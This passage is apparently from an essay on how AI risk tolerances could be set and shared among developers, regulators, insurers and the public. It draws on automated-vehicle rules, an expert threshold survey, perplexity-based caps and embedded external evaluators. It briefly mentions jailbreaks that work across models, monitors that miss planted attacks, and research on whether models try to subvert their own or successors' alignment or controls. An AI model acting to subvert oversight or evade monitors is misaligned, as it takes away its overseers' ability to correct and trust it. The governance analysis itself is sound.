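Ten developers might each run a model with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one model fails that year is 1% if the failures always coincide, perhaps because one jailbreak works on all ten models, and 10% if they never do. A regulator who wants to keep that overall chance at 1% without knowing how the failures are related has to make the individual limits add up to 1%. If an eleventh developer enters, the regulator has to lower some of the others' limits to make room for it.

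The same problem affects the tolerance per use. A model with a billion uses a year needed a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ to stay within 10⁻⁴ expected serious harms. If ten such models share that limit, each needs 10⁻⁸, and no developer can work out its own tolerance without knowing how much people use its rivals' models. Attackers also look for the weakest safeguards, so if nine developers tighten theirs and one doesn't, attackers will move to that one's model, and its violations will become more dangerous on average.

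### Counting only the added risk

Some developers would argue that they should answer only for the marginal risk, meaning the danger their own model adds. They would compare it with what people can already do using search engines, textbooks and rival models. If criminals have a 3% chance of carrying out some attack this year, and a new model would leave that chance at 3%, withholding the model would deprive users of its benefits without making anyone safer.

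That is a good argument about one release, but it works badly as a rule for many releases. Suppose the yearly risk of an attack starts at 1%, and each release may add up to 0.5 percentage points. If ten developers release models one after another and each adds 0.4 points, they all comply, but the risk rises to 5% because each developer measured from a baseline that earlier releases had raised.

Judging each model by the risk it adds to those already available can fail even with two models. Suppose the risk is 1% with neither model available and 3% with either or both, because an attacker needs only one. If one model is already available, the other adds no risk. Both developers can therefore truthfully report that keeping their model on the market adds no risk, although the two models together raise it from 1% to 3%.

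A regulator could fix the baseline at the risk level before the first release. The second developer in the sequence of ten would then break the limit, because the total added risk would reach 0.8 points. This limits the total added risk, but it favours whoever released first and may block a model even when blocking it makes nobody safer.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

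That last condition is weak by itself. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attempts and the rival's stopped 90%, OpenAI could lower its rate to 91%, letting through nine times as many attempts, and still be more protective than the rival. Most of the protection therefore comes from the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

### The careful and competent driver

Regulators of automated driving have already had to choose a comparison. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The Act doesn't put a number on either aim.

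A careful driver is a stricter standard than an average one. Suppose that people average five crashes per million miles, and that drunk, tired or distracted drivers cover a tenth of the miles but have half the crashes. Everyone else then crashes about 2.8 times per million miles. An automated car that crashes four times per million miles is safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one.

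The Act's other aim concerns total casualties. If cheap robotaxis doubled the distance people travel, casualties could rise even if each car were safer than a careful driver.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 lets manufacturers propose their own acceptance criteria, but a footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, derived from accident data for existing vehicles. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the system poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. At 25 miles per hour, the figure equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American average that Kalra and Paddock used. Demonstrating that rate would take 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three. Waymo's fleet had covered 350 million miles by early December, or about 14 million hours at the same speed, so even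 a record with no deaths would be too short.

UN Regulation 157, first adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping, compares the system with a mathematical model of a human driver. The regulation originally barred the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide whether a collision was preventable when another car cuts in, the accompanying guidance models an attentive driver who starts braking 0.75 seconds after recognizing the danger. If that driver would have avoided the collision, the system should avoid it too. A developer can run this comparison thousands of times a day in a simulator, but it covers only the situations that somebody has described, so passing it doesn't establish a violation probability on real roads.

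The shop could adopt a human baseline right away by checking its employees' conversations the same way it checks the agent's. But no careful and competent human is comparable to a model that can search thousands of computer systems for weaknesses overnight. Human mistakes are also spread across many people, while a single flaw in a widely used model can cause the same mistake everywhere at once.

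### Developers, regulators, insurers or the public

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the choice of how much risk to accept in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risks. Planning also includes deciding which impacts to focus on and whom to consult, so whoever controls it has a large influence on the tolerance.

Developers could set the tolerance, since they know their systems best and can revise a limit within days, but they profit from a loose limit while other people bear much of the harm. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, himself the head of an AI developer, warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that the probability of an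 AI disaster isn't fixed, but depends on how carefully developers train and test a model and on whether they are willing or required to hold it back. If he is right, setting a tolerance means deciding how much care developers should take, and developers have an obvious interest in that decision.

A regulator can set one limit for all ten developers and divide it among them, which no single developer can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar proposal in September 2026. He called for voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies (Mink, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). But regulators know less about the systems than developers do, and a government that wants its own companies to win may choose a loose limit.

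Insurers could put a price on the risk instead of capping it. A developer would pay more for a more dangerous system, which gives it a reason to keep reducing the risk even after meeting the legal limit. This works for the shop, whose disclosures are frequent enough to count, but poorly for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 10⁻⁴ yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year, but if the policy pays out at most $1 billion, a fair premium is only $100,000, or 1% of the expected cost the developer imposes on others.

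The public has the strongest claim to set the tolerance, because it bears the risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that in 2023 OpenAI's leaders wanted the limits on superintelligent systems to be decided democratically. But it is hard to find out what risk people would accept, because their answers may depend on how it is described. A yearly extinction risk of one in 10,000 is equivalent to 800,000 expected deaths a year, and the same person might accept the first description and reject the second.

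The formula ε ≤ L/(nh) gives the upper limit on ε from three inputs, which different groups could supply. The public and its representatives should decide L, the accepted harm. Developers can report n, the number of uses. Experts who don't work for the developer should estimate h, the chance that a violation causes serious harm, because that is where a company can most easily hide a convenient assumption.

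### What 166 experts thought

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on expert opinion in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

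| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether systems exceed thresholds | 1.28 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
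| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The clearest result is that the experts opposed letting companies set the thresholds. Even a temporary version, in which governments take over later, scored −1.03. The experts were much less sure what should replace company control. When asked how to justify a limit on risk, they gave nearly equal, lukewarm support to expert opinion (0.63), precedents from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about inferring a limit from the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving (−0.02).

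Their answers also averaged exactly zero on whether a system that exceeds a risk threshold should be barred from release, mainly because they thought the methods for estimating risk were unreliable. Many apparently want a limit on risk but don't want any decision to follow from it automatically.

Private-sector respondents were less keen on outside involvement. On whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, they averaged 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. Only about 25 respondents identified themselves as private-sector, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Schuett and colleagues also note that the survey never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made them look more popular than they are. The 45 people who responded to a parallel public consultation were self-selected and far too few to show how much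 AI risk the public would tolerate.

### Limits shared between labs

A developer who tightens its own limit may lose business to a less careful one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs can each gain 5 by releasing a risky model early, and each such release lowers both labs' payoffs by 4. Releasing leaves a lab better off by 1 whatever the other does, so both release and each ends up with 5 − 8 = −3, though each would have had 0 if neither had released.

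A penalty greater than 1 would change the outcome. If outsiders caught only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to exceed 2. A shared limit therefore depends on both checking and enforcement.

In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke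 the limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives a probability of 1/8 to each word fragment that actually comes next has a perplexity of 8. Better predictors score lower. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own measurements and argued that developers could use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

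Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system for pacing AI would need to mitigate. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and write code, so a limit based on loss could push labs to put more effort into that stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

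Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this loophole using open-weight models. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading labs, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap gave labs a reason to look for other improvements.

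An outsider could check a perplexity limit by running the model on secret text, provided all labs used the same text and the same unit of length. This would measure how well the model predicts text, but not how often it breaks a rule. But the safeguards required at each limit could include a tolerance, such as requiring a lab to show that its monitors miss at most 5% of planted attacks. The lab could support that claim at 95% confidence if its monitors caught all of 59 independent, representative attacks.

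### What embedded assessors could check

Someone independent would have to choose those attacks and watch the test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees had received access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and with rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

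Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders need this access. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. An assessor with access to Anthropic's logs could have found the eleven-month gap in its classifier coverage by comparing them with the company's policy.

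For a stated tolerance, such an assessor could use existing methods to check most of what readers of a safety report must take on trust: how the developer sampled the cases, whether anyone changed the model during the test, what the denominator counts, and whether the developer left out failed runs.

The assessors at OpenAI have narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. The review is directly relevant to the judge's miss rate, which a reader needs to correct a reported bound.

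Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month, six-person investigation of whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. At five minutes a case and 1,800 working hours a year, six people could read about 43,000 cases in that time if they did nothing else. If those were a random sample of independent cases and none contained a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate would be about 0.007% at 95% confidence. That would be useful evidence about ordinary misconduct, but the bound is about 700 times too high to support a tolerance of 10⁻⁷.

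Outside assessors may not have enough access to reach a definite finding. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that this could happen in Apollo's pilot with OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but says it falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which matters because a report of "no violations found" means little unless readers know what the assessors were allowed to examine.

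### Where evidence could help and where it couldn't

Better data would narrow several of these disputes. To learn whether ten developers pose ten separate risks, testers could try each successful jailbreak on all ten companies' models and publish how often it works on more than one. To measure added risk, researchers could give the same difficult task to three similar groups of people, one with no AI, one with the models already available, and one with those models plus the new one. The results would show how much the new model adds to today's baseline and how far existing models have already raised that baseline.

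Pollsters could ask a representative sample about the same risk in different words, with and without mentioning the expected benefits. If the answers barely changed, a legislature could reasonably use them to set L. If they varied widely, the legislature would have to rely on longer deliberation, perhaps by a panel of citizens who hear from experts on both sides.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 20 of them pedestrians, and automated cars would kill 50, 30 of them pedestrians. The automated cars would save 50 lives a year, but ten more pedestrians would die, and many of them would never have chosen to ride in one. Whether the city should allow the cars depends on what it owes those pedestrians, which no one can determine by collecting more crash data.
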